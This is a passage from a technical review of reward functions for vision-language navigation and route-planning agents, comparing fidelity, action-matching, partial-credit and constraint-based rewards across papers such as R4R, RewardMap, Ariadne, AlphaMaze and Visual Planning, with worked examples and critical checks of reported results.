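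Ilharco and colleagues tested whether nDTW agrees with human judgment by asking nine people to rank paths by how much they would want a robot to take each one, given an instructed path. nDTW matched the human ranking better than CLS did in 162 sets of paths and worse in 46. SDTW matched it better than SPL did in 219 sets and worse in 17.

### Room-for-Room and the first fidelity rewards

Jain and colleagues also built a dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), in which the shortest route is usually not the prescribed one. They joined pairs of R2R paths where one ends within a distance ε of the other's start, linking them by the shortest connection and appending the second instruction to the first. In one example, the agent must go out of a door and wait, then turn around and enter a bedroom. Two paths with three instructions each yield nine joined instructions, and the training set has 233,613 examples.

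In the R4R training set, the average reference route is 20.6 metres long and the average shortest route is 10.5 metres, so an agent that follows the reference route exactly gets an SPL of only about 0.5. In one example from the R4R paper, a path straight to the goal gets an SPL of 1.0 and a CLS of 0.23, while a path that closely follows the described route gets an SPL of 0.17 and a CLS of 0.87.

They then trained an existing VLN agent with either a goal reward or a reward that included CLS. In unseen buildings, the CLS reward raised CLS on R4R from 20.4 to 34.6 percent and cut the average final distance from the goal from 8.45 to 8.08 metres. They also gave each agent only the last five tokens of the instruction. The goal-trained agent's CLS stayed at 20.4, which suggests that it had barely used the rest. The CLS-trained agent's score fell to 25.3, so it had learned to use the earlier part.

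Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own implementation and a reward based on nDTW. After each move, the agent receives an amount proportional to the rise in nDTW, which compares the walk so far with the whole reference route. A successful agent also receives 1 − d_T/ε at the end. Over the episode, the step rewards add up to the nDTW of the finished walk minus the tiny nDTW of the starting point alone. As with practical progress rewards, no final term cancels this total, so the reward can change which route is best, as intended.

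If the constant of proportionality is 1, the total reward is 1.98 for route B, 1.90 for route B with the wrong step, and 1.15 for route A. The goal reward, which adds 1 for success or −1 for failure to a reward for progress, is 7 for each of the three walks.

The results in unseen buildings, in percent, were:

| Agent | R2R SR | R2R nDTW | R2R SDTW | R4R SR | R4R nDTW | R4R SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
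| Random | 5.1 | 27.9 | 3.6 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Goal reward | 43.7 | 54.4 | 36.1 | 28.7 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
| nDTW reward | 44.4 | 58.3 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 30.4 | 12.6 |

Dividing SDTW by SR gives the average nDTW of the successful walks, which for the goal-trained agent is 0.83 on R2R and 0.40 on R4R. When the agent reached the goal, it had usually kept close to the reference route on R2R and usually strayed from it on R4R. This is direct evidence that the conflict between reaching the goal and following the route does not show up on R2R.

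By the same division, the nDTW reward raised the figure for successful walks on R4R only to 0.44. The advantage of the fidelity reward in CLS fell from 14 points in the first paper to 2 in the second, because the goal-trained agent scored 33.4 in the second paper and 20.4 in the first. The second paper's random walker scored 22.3, higher than the first paper's goal-trained agent. Rewarding fidelity helped in both experiments, but most of the original gain probably reflects a weak baseline.

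Later work moved away from these rewards and from this dataset. *Evolving Graphical Planner* (2020) trained an agent on R4R by imitation alone and reported gains of 7.0 points in CLS and 5.0 in nDTW over other architectures. *Room-Across-Room* (2020), which introduced RxR, replaced joined paths with the shortest routes through a chosen sequence of rooms. These routes vary widely in length, so an agent gains little by learning the typical length.

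### Matching the expert's next actions

Some recent rewards compare the agent's next few actions with the expert's instead of comparing whole routes. Written out for n = 6 actions, the reward in Qi and colleagues' VLN-R1 is

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \, [a_k = a_k^*]$$

where a_k is the model's action, a*_k is the expert's, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if not. The weight γ is below 1.

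*MapDream* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward. Its agent first draws a small overhead map of its surroundings from camera images and the instruction, then uses it to predict the next few actions. The reward is the number of correct actions before the first mistake (a prefix reward), plus 1 if the answer has the right format. Shen and colleagues also use a prefix reward for Ariadne's mazes.

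Here are the two rewards for the first six moves on the small map when route B is the expert's route, with γ = 0.8 chosen only for illustration.

| First six moves | Correct prefix | Time-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Route B: down, down, down, right, right, right | 6 | 3.69 |
| One wrong step and recovery: down, right, left, down, down, right | 1 | 1.33 |
| Route A: down, right, right, right, right, up | 1 | 1.92 |

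The time-weighted reward is higher for route A than for the agent that corrects its mistake and follows the directions. The corrected moves come two positions late, so most no longer line up with the expert's, while route A happens to go right where route B does. This holds for any γ between 0 and 1. The prefix reward gives no credit for such coincidences, but it gives none for the recovery either, so both attempts get the same score.

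Neither reward gives credit for an equally good route that differs from the expert's. To cross an open floor diagonally, the expert might go right and then down. An agent that goes down and then right reaches the same cell in the same number of moves but earns 0 for its actions under both rewards.

How often this matters depends on how often good walks depart from the expert's. Kåsene and Lison (2025), in *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models*, give a rough idea. They trained a VLM on R2R by imitation, placed it at each point of the expert's route in unseen buildings, and counted the episodes in which it chose the expert's action every time. It did so in 3 percent of episodes with turn and move commands, and in 15 percent when it picked among neighbouring viewpoints. Walking on its own, it succeeded in 27 and 38 percent of episodes, respectively. Because the model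 always takes its most probable action, it would also succeed on its own in any episode where it matched the expert at every point. The match and success counts use different sets of instructions, but if they are comparable, about nine in ten successful walks with turn and move commands departed from the expert's actions somewhere, as did about six in ten with neighbouring viewpoints.

In VLN-R1, the problem is limited to a single answer of six actions, because the model never moves through an environment during reinforcement learning. Each of the 20,000 training prompts comes from a recorded point on an expert's route, so the model gets no practice recovering from mistakes.

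MapDream's training uses sequences of several steps, but Lian and colleagues do not specify what counts as the correct action once the agent has left the route. If the correct action is still the one recorded for that step, one wrong turn can make every later label useless. If a planner computes a new correct action from the agent's current position, the agent loses reward only for the rest of one short prediction, and its first step back earns reward. MapDream's supervised stage includes exploratory walks that leave the expert's route, so the agent has some experience of recovering.

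Qi and colleagues' comparison of reward weights is consistent with this. Before reinforcement learning, the model had an SR of 24.9 on R2R-CE. Rewarding only a complete match lowered it to 23.8, and weighting all six positions equally left it almost unchanged at 25.0. Linearly decreasing weights raised it to 28.3, and exponentially decreasing weights raised it to 30.2. One explanation is that matches late in the answer are more often accidental, because an earlier mistake has already put the agent somewhere else. Nobody has compared the exponential weights with MapDream's prefix rule on the same model.

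Lian and colleagues' reward also improved performance, although it has no term for reaching the goal. In an ablation on R2R-CE, reinforcement learning raised SR from 42.2 to 45.6 and SPL from 36.5 to 40.5. Neither paper reports nDTW. Lian and colleagues infer from the agent's high SPL that its successful walks stay close to the reference routes. This inference is reasonable for R2R-CE but not for RxR-CE, where shortcuts can raise SPL.

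### Distance from a reference path in driving

Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, rewards distance from the reference instead of matching actions. The model is a VLM that sees the road from a car, often near construction work, and writes 20 points on the camera image for the car to follow. It gets a reward for correct format and a planning reward

$$R = -\log(1 + \text{ADE}) - \log(1 + \text{FDE})$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between each predicted point and the reference point with the same index. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last predicted point and the last reference point.

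This reward penalizes a single error in the middle of the path only lightly. If one middle point is 100 pixels off and the rest are exact, ADE is 5 and the reward is −1.79. If the last point is off instead, the reward is −6.41, because that point counts in both terms. The paths are compared point by point, so the right path with the wrong spacing also gets a lower reward. So does a safe path around the other side of an obstacle, and the formula has no term for collisions.

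In Oh's study, after supervised fine-tuning on 4,344 examples, reinforcement learning on another 1,086 reduced average displacement error (ADE) from 4.12 to 3.62 percent of the image size on straight paths and from 5.31 to 4.83 percent on curved ones. The study also varied the share of straight (easy) and curved (hard) examples in the data, and tested the models on a second dataset, which contains unusual road hazards. That dataset has no reference paths, so its safety score depends on whether a path enters the boxes around objects, how many it enters and how deeply.

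| Easy to hard examples | ADE, easy | ADE, hard | Safety score, balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 3.84 | 5.05 | 0.58 |
| 7:3 | 5.55 | 6.70 | 0.64 |
| 6:4 | 3.62 | 4.83 | 0.45 |

The model closest to the reference paths had the lowest safety score, and the model farthest from them on average had the highest. A model trained on all the examples with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.60. *LaViPlan*'s two main results come from different models, the best accuracy from the 6:4 mixture and the best safety from the 7:3 mixture.

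Oh's explanation is that the reference path is not always the safest, and that harder examples teach the model to consider other paths. But the 6:4 mixture has the most hard examples and the lowest safety score, which Oh attributes to having too many of them. The results from three models on two datasets show that closeness to a reference path is a poor substitute for measuring collisions, though they cannot establish that accuracy and safety conflict. Oh also recommends including safety directly in the reward.

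### Success-only training has also raised nDTW

SimpleVLN, which rewards agents only for reaching the goal, raised nDTW, a measure of how closely a path matches the reference path, on RxR-CE for all four of its models. If rewarding success also teaches agents to follow the prescribed route, designers could drop fidelity rewards, which are biased against equally good alternative routes.

A VLN agent rewarded only for reaching its goal still has some reason to follow the route, because it doesn't know where the goal is and has to find it from the instruction. The safest way to do that is often to follow each part in turn. Ilharco and colleagues' goal-trained agent also had a much higher nDTW than the random walker. But if the last sentence of the instruction is enough to identify the goal, or the agent can see the goal from the start, the success reward no longer penalizes a shortcut.

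The rise in nDTW doesn't show how often SimpleVLN's agents took such shortcuts. Turning failures into successes can raise average nDTW even if the successful walks follow their instructions no better than before. Dividing SDTW by SR would separate the two effects. Success can also rise without fidelity. When Kåsene and Lison removed an automatic turn before each forward move, SR rose from 25 to 29 percent, while CLS fell from 0.45 to 0.44.

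SimpleVLN's agents had also learned from expert routes before reinforcement learning began, so the success reward may only have preserved an existing habit of following directions. Hong and colleagues did not train a matching agent on a fidelity reward, which might have raised nDTW further. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, one copy with each reward, and report nDTW for successful walks whose reference route is much longer than the shortest route.

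## Rewards for reading a route off a map image

When a VLM writes a whole route at once, training has no intermediate positions from which to measure progress and can score only the finished answer. If the score is all or nothing, a model may write eight routes for a hard map and score zero on all of them.

### Groups in which every answer fails

When all eight answers in a group score zero, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so only the drift penalty affects the update. A reward for correct formatting doesn't help once every answer earns it.

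In *RewardMap*, Feng, Tuo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem on ReasonMap, an earlier benchmark by Feng and others. The model receives a high-resolution transit map and writes a route between two stations, naming each line and transfer. Long questions also cover the stops along the way. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 7.1 percent on the long questions, with harder questions given more weight.

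If every question had a 7.1 percent chance of success, all eight answers in a group would fail about 55 percent of the time. The share is higher in practice because real questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solved the same 7 percent of questions and never solved the rest, no group would be useful, because the eight answers in each group would either all succeed or all fail. A group with a single success does produce an update, but the update depends heavily on that one answer, which may have been lucky.

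### Partial credit on transit maps

Feng and colleagues changed both the reward and the order of the training questions. Their reward is

$$R = W\,(R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{detail}})$$

The format term checks that the answer follows the required layout, and the correctness term comes from ReasonMap's route checker. The detail term gives partial credit. In the published algorithm, it starts at 0 and rises by 2 if the journey starts or ends at the right station, by 4 if the first line is right, and by 1 each time a leg ends at the station where the next begins. It falls by 5 for each leg beyond the number the journey needs, and the total cannot exceed 10.

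W is the sum of a weight for the map and a weight for the question. The scores in the ablations match map weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 for easy, medium and hard maps, plus 0.5 if the journey needs a transfer.

Suppose the right answer is the Red Line from Airport to Central, then the Blue Line from Central to Museum, on a medium map. The model gets the first leg right but then takes the Green Line, which doesn't go to Museum. It earns 2 for the end stations, 4 for the Red Line and 1 for joining the two legs at Central, which makes 7. Feng and colleagues don't give the sizes of the other two rewards. If each is worth 1, the answer earns

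$$1.7 \times (1 + 0 + 0.5 \times 7) = 7.65$$

Suppose this nearly correct answer is one of a group of four, all of them wrong. Another answer takes the Green Line directly from Airport to Museum, which gives it a detail score of 2 and a reward of 3.4. The last two name the wrong line and the wrong stations in the right format, so they each get a reward of 1.7. Subtracting the group mean of 3.61 gives the nearly correct answer an advantage of +4.04, the direct Green Line answer −0.21 and the other two −1.91 each. If the reward covered only format and correctness, all four would get the same reward and an advantage of zero.

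The fully correct answer also gets a detail score of 7 under the same published algorithm, because only the first line's name earns credit. Its total is 9.35, so the journey on the wrong second line receives 82 percent of the full reward. The training code may well give credit for later lines too, because otherwise a correct journey would need four transfers to reach the limit of 10, and the limit would be almost pointless.

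The difficulty weight W multiplies the reward for every answer to the same question equally. The usual GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel W out of the advantages. Feng and colleagues' printed formula only subtracts the mean, so a question with a weight of 2 counts twice as much in the update as one with a weight of 1. Anyone who copies this reward into standard GRPO code should check that the weights still affect the advantages.

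The second change is ReasonMap-Plus, a set of 4,018 easier questions about the same maps. A program derives the answers from lists of lines and stops. The yes-or-no questions are about whether two stations are on the same line, or whether a station is on a given line. The counting questions are about the number of lines on the map, the number of lines through a station, or the number of stops between two stations. The yes-or-no answers are balanced, so always answering "yes" is no better than guessing.

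Training starts with yes-or-no questions, moves on to counting, and ends with route planning, with questions in random order within each stage. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, more than 99 percent of its groups of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones, which gives GRPO a training signal from the start. What the model learns about reading lines and stations should then improve its first attempts at route planning.

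### How much RewardMap added

All the trained models in the next table start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures are weighted accuracies, in percent, on maps of cities not used in training.

| Model and training | ReasonMap, short | ReasonMap, long | ReasonMap-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 7.1 | 44.2 |
| GRPO on planning questions, plain reward | 26.2 | 26.0 | 44.6 |
| GRPO on planning questions, new reward | 29.1 | 30.0 | 45.2 |
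| Supervised on easier questions, then GRPO on planning | 28.8 | 30.4 | 60.5 |
| GRPO on all questions, plain reward | 29.5 | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| GRPO on all questions, new reward | 30.6 | 30.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO in stages, plain reward | 30.6 | 31.5 | 73.1 |
| RewardMap (stages and new reward) | 31.5 | 31.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 26.7 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.2 | 38.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 41.2 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
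| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 89.0 |

With RewardMap training, a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a model ten times its size without this training. It also scores slightly higher than Seed1.5-VL, a closed model from 2025, on the easier questions, but far lower than GPT-5 in every column of the results table.

On this model, plain GRPO with only 696 planning questions and the plain reward still achieved about three quarters of RewardMap's total gain on long questions. Adding the easier questions raised the score by another 3.5 points, and the new reward and the stages together added 2.3. Groups without any success become rarer as the model improves. At 26 percent accuracy, the same calculation as before gives complete failure in only 9 percent of groups.

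The problem was more serious for a weaker model. Plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 8.7 to 11.5 percent on short questions and from 8.0 to 10.5 percent on long ones, while RewardMap reached 19.4 and 15.9 percent. The comparison favours RewardMap because it also trained on the easier questions, and there is no run of plain GRPO on both sets for this model. Still, the result fits the idea that partial credit and easier questions help most when success is rare.

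The planning scores of the individual ablations are too close to rank with confidence. ReasonMap's test set has 312 questions, so a 2-point gain is about six questions, and each setting has only one reported score. Both changes helped on short and long questions, so the gains are less likely to be pure noise. The rise from 67.6 to 74.3 on ReasonMap-Plus, which has 1,448 test questions, is much more reliable.

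RewardMap's standard weight for the detail term is 0.5, which is not clearly the best. Raising it to 0.7 slightly improved the scores on the two sets of planning questions, to 32.0 and 32.2 percent, but slightly lowered the score on the easier questions, to 72.8 percent. A weight of 0.3 did slightly worse on all three sets. Grouping the training questions into fewer, coarser stages removed most of the benefit on short planning questions, where the score was 29.6 percent.

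The training also helped on tasks without transit maps, raising the average score across six other benchmarks from 68.8 to 72.3 percent. The largest change Feng and colleagues report in these benchmarks was on the maze questions in SpatialEval, a test of spatial reasoning, where accuracy rose from 19.6 to 57.2 percent.

### Ariadne's reward and the straight route

Shen and colleagues went the other way, training on mazes and testing on transit maps. Ariadne, their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned from 4,700 maze pictures whose solutions have 1 to 5 moves and at most two turns. The correctness reward depends on the length of the answer and on the number of turns, meaning changes of direction between one move and the next. If the stored solution has n moves and t turns, and the model's first k moves match it and contain t_k turns, then

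$$R = \begin{cases} 0.2 \cdot n \cdot t & \text{if the whole answer matches} \\ 0.1 \cdot k \cdot t_k & \text{if only the first } k \text{ moves match} \end{cases}$$

If route A on the small map is the stored solution, a full match earns 0.2 × 6 × 2 = 2.4. An answer that gets the first five moves right and the last one wrong earns 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5. An answer that gets only the first move right earns nothing, because a single move contains no turn.

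A correct route along a straight corridor therefore also earns nothing. Going from (0,1) to (4,1) takes four moves to the right and no turns, so the reward is 0.2 × 4 × 0 = 0, the same as for a wrong answer. This is inferred from the formula, but the paper's algorithm also multiplies by the number of turns, so the problem isn't only in the formula. Shen and colleagues don't mention this and describe full matches as receiving the maximum reward. Their code might differ, for example by adding 1 to the number of turns.

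If the code follows the published algorithm, mazes with a straight route give no correctness signal. One-move mazes alone make up 21 percent of the training set by Shen and colleagues' count, and longer straight routes add to that share. Separate rewards for the format of the answer and of the reasoning still apply, so the model would learn only formatting from these mazes. On the remaining mazes, a failed answer earns partial credit only if it gets past the first turn.

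The multiplication was meant to give harder mazes more reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes much of that effect, as it does with RewardMap's difficulty weights. If some answers in a group match completely and the rest earn 0, the advantages are the same whether a full match earns 0.4 or 2.4.

### Longer mazes and real maps

Shen and colleagues tested both models on mazes with 1 to 10 moves and up to four turns, sampling eight answers per maze. The untrained model's success rate fell to zero at three moves. Ariadne solved over 50 percent of the three-move mazes, but its success rate collapsed at five moves. The paper also shows individual successes at six and eight moves, so success from five moves on is very rare but not impossible.

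Shen and colleagues conclude that training on short routes generalizes to longer ones. The results on length don't support this, because the training set included mazes of three, four and five moves, and the new collapse point is at the edge of that range, not beyond it. The results on turns are better evidence. Training mazes had at most two turns, and success on mazes with three turns rose from 0 to just over 10 percent, which is real but small generalization.

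On real maps, Shen and colleagues report average improvements of 24 percent on ReasonMap and 16 percent on MapBench, a set of maps of places such as malls, zoos and trails. The 24 percent is a relative gain. Weighted accuracy on ReasonMap's long questions rose from 6.00 to 7.47 percent, a gain of 1.47 points, or about five questions out of 312. A separate score for the quality of long answers rose from 4.51 to 5.15, while the score for short answers fell from 3.73 to 3.67.

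Feng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 7.12 percent on long questions. The two teams' measurements differ by 1.12 points, nearly as much as Ariadne gained. Training the model directly on 696 transit questions with plain GRPO raised its score to 26 percent, so mazes were a poor substitute for transit maps. A large part of the transit task is reading coloured lines and station names, which mazes don't have.

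The MapBench score is the length of the model's route divided by the length of the shortest route, so lower is better. It improved in all nine categories, most on trails, from 2.29 to 1.47, and hardly at all in malls, from 1.43 to 1.41. But a length ratio doesn't show whether a route crosses walls. On the small map, the straight line through the building would score 4/6 = 0.67, better than the shortest passable route. Shen and colleagues show examples in which Ariadne stays on paths that the untrained model leaves, but they don't report how often it does so.

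### A validity reward that doesn't check walls

Ariadne's mazes come from AlphaMaze, a project that trained a text-only language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model reads a list of the cells in a five-by-five maze, with the walls around each cell described in words, so its results measure route planning, not image reading.

*AlphaMaze* (Dao and Vu, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 500,000 worked examples and then applied GRPO. When fine-tuned to write the moves directly, without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 0 percent on a test of 100 mazes. Fine-tuning with reasoning raised the score to 86 percent, and 1,600 steps of GRPO raised it further to 93 percent.

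Dao and Vu call the last gain statistically significant but report no test. Comparing 86 with 93 successes out of 100 as two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.11, which most researchers would not call significant. Both models faced the same mazes, so a paired comparison could give a lower p-value, but it would need the results for each maze. Dao and Vu had set aside 30,000 mazes for testing and could have resolved the question by using more of them.

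The project's reward has a term for validity, and a reader might expect it to check whether the route is passable. Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025) listed the terms in a post that was also titled *AlphaMaze*:

| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Final route matches the solution | 2.0 |
| Validity | Moves use only the words for up, down, left and right | 0.5 |
| Strict format | Exact layout, including line breaks | 0.5 |
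| Soft format | Reasoning tags present | 0.5 |
| Tags | One opening and one closing tag | up to 0.25 |

The validity term checks only the route's vocabulary, not whether the route is passable. A correctly formatted route that goes through a wall scores 1.75 out of a possible 3.75, and so would a passable route that differs from the stored solution. Such alternative routes should be rare here, because the method that generates these mazes normally leaves only one route between any two cells, apart from backtracking. They would be common on an ordinary map with several good routes.

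Once all the answers in a group are properly formatted, the 1.75 points cancel, and GRPO can learn only from the all-or-nothing term. This works for AlphaMaze because the fine-tuned model often succeeds. But a group also gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all four answers are correct, which would happen in about 55 percent of groups at a success rate of 86 percent on every maze. Without the fine-tuning, Dao and colleagues found GRPO difficult, because the model struggled to learn the task and wrote more text than its context could hold.

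The later paper instead describes a reward of 0.2 per solution step for a correct answer and 0.5 for each permitted movement word. If this is taken literally, a correct four-move answer with proper reasoning tags would earn 3.05, while 20 movement words in any order would earn over 10. The post's version, which gives the 0.5 only once, is more plausible, and the paper's wording is probably loose.

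Dao and Vu also report that GRPO led to more self-correction, with the model sometimes abandoning a wrong path halfway. They compare this with the "aha moments" in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model in which such behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning. But 250,000 of AlphaMaze's fine-tuning examples, half the total, show a failed attempt, a message to reset and then the correct route. The model had therefore been trained on self-correction before GRPO, which may have made this behaviour more frequent or more effective.

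### Planning in images

*Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no text at all. Its planner is a 7-billion-parameter image generator trained only on pictures and video. Given a picture of a grid, it draws the grid after each successive move until the figure reaches the goal. A program compares each new picture with the previous one to identify the move. The reward is +1 for a move that shortens the remaining distance, 0 for any other permitted move, and −5 for an impossible one, such as when the figure passes through a wall or disappears from the picture.

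The researchers first trained the planner to imitate the best routes. This planner was a poor starting point for GRPO because it drew nearly the same next picture every time, so the rewards in a group were identical. They started instead from a model trained on random walks, which draws valid but aimless moves. This model solved 11.1 percent of the tasks in FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, and GRPO raised this to 91.6 percent.

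The measure is exact match, which counts a route as correct if and only if it is valid and as short as possible. The three tasks are FrozenLake, mazes, and MiniBehavior, where the agent must also pick up a printer and put it on a table.

| Model and training | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised, writes moves | 68.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 |
| Image planner, supervised | 75.4 | 59.0 | 33.8 |
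| Image planner, GRPO | 91.6 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

GRPO also made impossible moves rarer. The supervised planner failed with an impossible move in about 30 percent of mazes, and the GRPO-trained planner did so in 6 percent. These figures are each planner's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that included an impossible move. Because it draws every step, however, the image planner produces about 819 tokens per task on FrozenLake, compared with 11 for the supervised text model.

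### Two rewards for text planners

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason in text and write a list of moves for FrozenLake, using GRPO with two different rewards. One averages the scores of +1, 0 and −5 over all moves, counting every move after an impossible one as impossible too. The other is the progress rate, the share of a shortest route that the answer follows before first leaving it.

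Dividing by the number of moves encourages very short answers, because a single good move averages 1, the same as a complete shortest route. To prevent this, the researchers padded any answer shorter than the shortest route with impossible moves.

| Answer | Average, no filling | Average, with filling | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, 6 moves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Route B, 10 moves | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
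| First three moves of route A | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| First move of route A | 1.00 | −4.00 | 0.17 |
| Straight line through the building | −5.00 | −5.00 | 0.00 |

The averaged reward, once filled up, favours any answer that reaches the goal over open ground, even by a detour. Under the progress rate, route B scores barely higher than the straight line, because it leaves the shortest route after one move. The test uses exact match, which gives no credit for detours, so the progress rate is closer to what the test measures. The progress rate also gave the better result, 60.1 percent compared with 54.4 percent for the averaged reward. Xu and colleagues add that the averaged reward ignores order, so an answer that starts well and then wanders can score as high as one that wanders first.

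Neither reward matched supervised fine-tuning, which scored 68.6 percent, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings limited gains for text planners. But the better reward raised the model's score more than sevenfold, from the 8.2 percent it solved when reasoning step by step without training. The comparison also puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because the text models apparently had no preparatory stage before GRPO, whereas the image planner had one. Nobody tried GRPO on the fine-tuned text model, although fine-tuning followed by GRPO worked for AlphaMaze.

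Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the text models misread the picture. They trained two further versions to describe the grid before writing the moves, one with coordinates and one with letters for the cells. The descriptions were wrong in 25.7 and 22.3 percent of cases, and the exact-match scores were 74.4 and 73.1 percent, so the share of failed routes was close to the share of wrong descriptions. A wrong description can still lead to a correct route, so the failed routes may not all come from wrong descriptions, but the figures suggest that planning from a correct description was rarely the main difficulty. A reward that scores only the moves doesn't identify which cell the model misread.

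The image planner was trained on FrozenLake grids of up to six cells a side. It solved 82.4 percent of six-by-six grids but only 20.4 percent of seven-by-seven ones. On seven-by-seven mazes it solved 10.0 percent, barely more than the 9.2 percent solved by the planner trained by imitation.

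## Keeping the agent on passable ground

A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a preference, such as keeping the route short or away from walls. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable route must meet. Map validity is a constraint because a robot can't use a route that goes through even one wall.

Whether ground counts as passable depends on the robot and the task. Stairs, for example, suit a humanoid robot but not a wheeled one (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation*). An instruction to stay on paved surfaces can also rule out grass that the robot could cross.

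Designers have five main ways to enforce the constraint, in rising order of strictness. They can subtract a penalty for each violation, multiply the reward by zero, limit the average number of violations, remove forbidden actions, or let a conventional planner draw the final route. The first three methods work only through training, so a trained agent can still leave passable ground. The last two directly control how the agent moves.

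### Subtracting a penalty

Suppose that arriving on the small map is worth 1, each move costs 0.1 and each blocked cell costs a further p. A route that reaches the goal in T moves and crosses N blocked cells earns

$$R = 1 - 0.1\,T - pN$$

The straight line through the building has 4 moves and 3 blocked cells, so it earns 0.6 − 3p. Route A earns 0.4. The agent therefore earns more by taking the line when p is below 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

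Now suppose building work closes the three cells of row 1 between the building and the hedge. Route B becomes the best allowed route, but it earns 0 because its ten moves cancel the value of arriving. The line earns more than route B as long as p is below 0.2.

| Route | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the building | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
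| Route A, while row 1 is open | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Route B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A penalty of 0.1 therefore works on the original map but not on the altered one. In general, the penalty per blocked cell must exceed the total penalty for the moves that the shortcut saves, divided by the number of blocked cells it crosses. Thin walls with long detours need the largest penalties. For example, a shortcut that crosses one blocked cell and saves eight moves needs a penalty above 0.8.

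GRPO makes the threshold sharper. Suppose a group contains two copies of route A and two of the line. With p = 0.06, the line earns 0.42 and route A earns 0.40, so the line gets an advantage of +1 and route A gets −1. With p = 0.07, the line earns 0.39 and the advantages swap. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reward difference of only 0.01 or 0.02 produces a full-sized update.

Setting p to 1, the value of arriving, would make every route through a wall earn less than stopping at once, on any map. But an agent that is unsure what it sees may then become too cautious. If route A carries some risk of clipping one blocked cell, the attempt is worthwhile only if that risk is below 40 percent with a penalty of 1, or below 8 percent with a penalty of 5.

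A large penalty determines which policy is best, but it doesn't ensure that training finds that policy. Xu and colleagues' image planner still made some impossible moves after training, despite the heavy penalty for them.

### A graded reward for staying near roads

Some rewards depend on how far the agent is from passable ground. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Based Next GPS Location Prediction Model by Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a VLM that sees a street map with twelve recorded positions from a trip and predicts the thirteenth. If e is the distance in pixels from the prediction to the true position, and q is the distance to the nearest road, the two main rewards are

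$$R_{\text{distance}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{400}\right), \qquad R_{\text{road}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{q}{40}\right)$$

Within these ranges, moving 10 pixels closer to a road gains 0.25, while moving 10 pixels closer to the true position gains only 0.025. One would expect such a steep reward to pull predictions onto the roads. The results for the city of Chengdu, in metres, were:

| Training | Mean prediction error | Mean distance to nearest road |
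|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 430.9 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, no road reward | 338.9 | 58.8 |
| GRPO, 1 on a road and 0 off it | 314.0 | 59.0 |
| GRPO, graded road reward | 253.2 | 55.6 |

The graded reward cut the prediction error by a quarter but brought predictions only about 3 metres closer to a road. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it encourages the model to reason in line with the road network, but the small change in road distance gives this little support. The all-or-nothing version didn't reduce the distance, perhaps because few predictions landed exactly on a road, so most groups had no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

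This road reward encourages predictions on roads but does not require them. A prediction on the wrong road still earns the full reward, and one in the middle of a block can offset the lost reward by being closer to the true position.

### Multiplying the reward by zero

Multiplication prevents that kind of compensation. Let M be 1 if the whole route is passable and 0 if any part of it is not. The reward for a route that arrives is then

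$$R = M\,(1 - 0.1\,T)$$

The line through the building now gets a reward of 0 no matter how many moves it saves, and there is no penalty to tune. Route A still gets 0.4, so the reward works on the original map.

With row 1 closed, however, route B also earns 0 (1 − 0.1 × 10), so the reward does not favor it over the line. If the allowed route took 12 moves, it would earn −0.2, which is less than the line earns. Multiplication enforces the constraint only if every allowed route to the goal scores above zero. SPL meets this condition. Route B is then the shortest passable route and would earn 1.

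Multiplication also removes any distinction between minor and severe violations. A route that clips one corner of a building gets the same reward as one that crosses all of it, so a group in which every route leaves passable ground gives GRPO no learning signal.

*STEER* (2026) uses a multiplied reward in driving. Its model sees the road through a car's front camera and writes eight points for the next four seconds, and a variant of GRPO trains it on a standard driving score:

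$$S = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. NC is 1 if the car is not at fault in any collision, and 0.5 or 0 if it is, depending on severity. The terms in the sum measure time to collision, progress and comfort. A car that makes no progress but passes every other test gets 7/12, or 0.58, so this score avoids the tie between a slow allowed route and a forbidden one.

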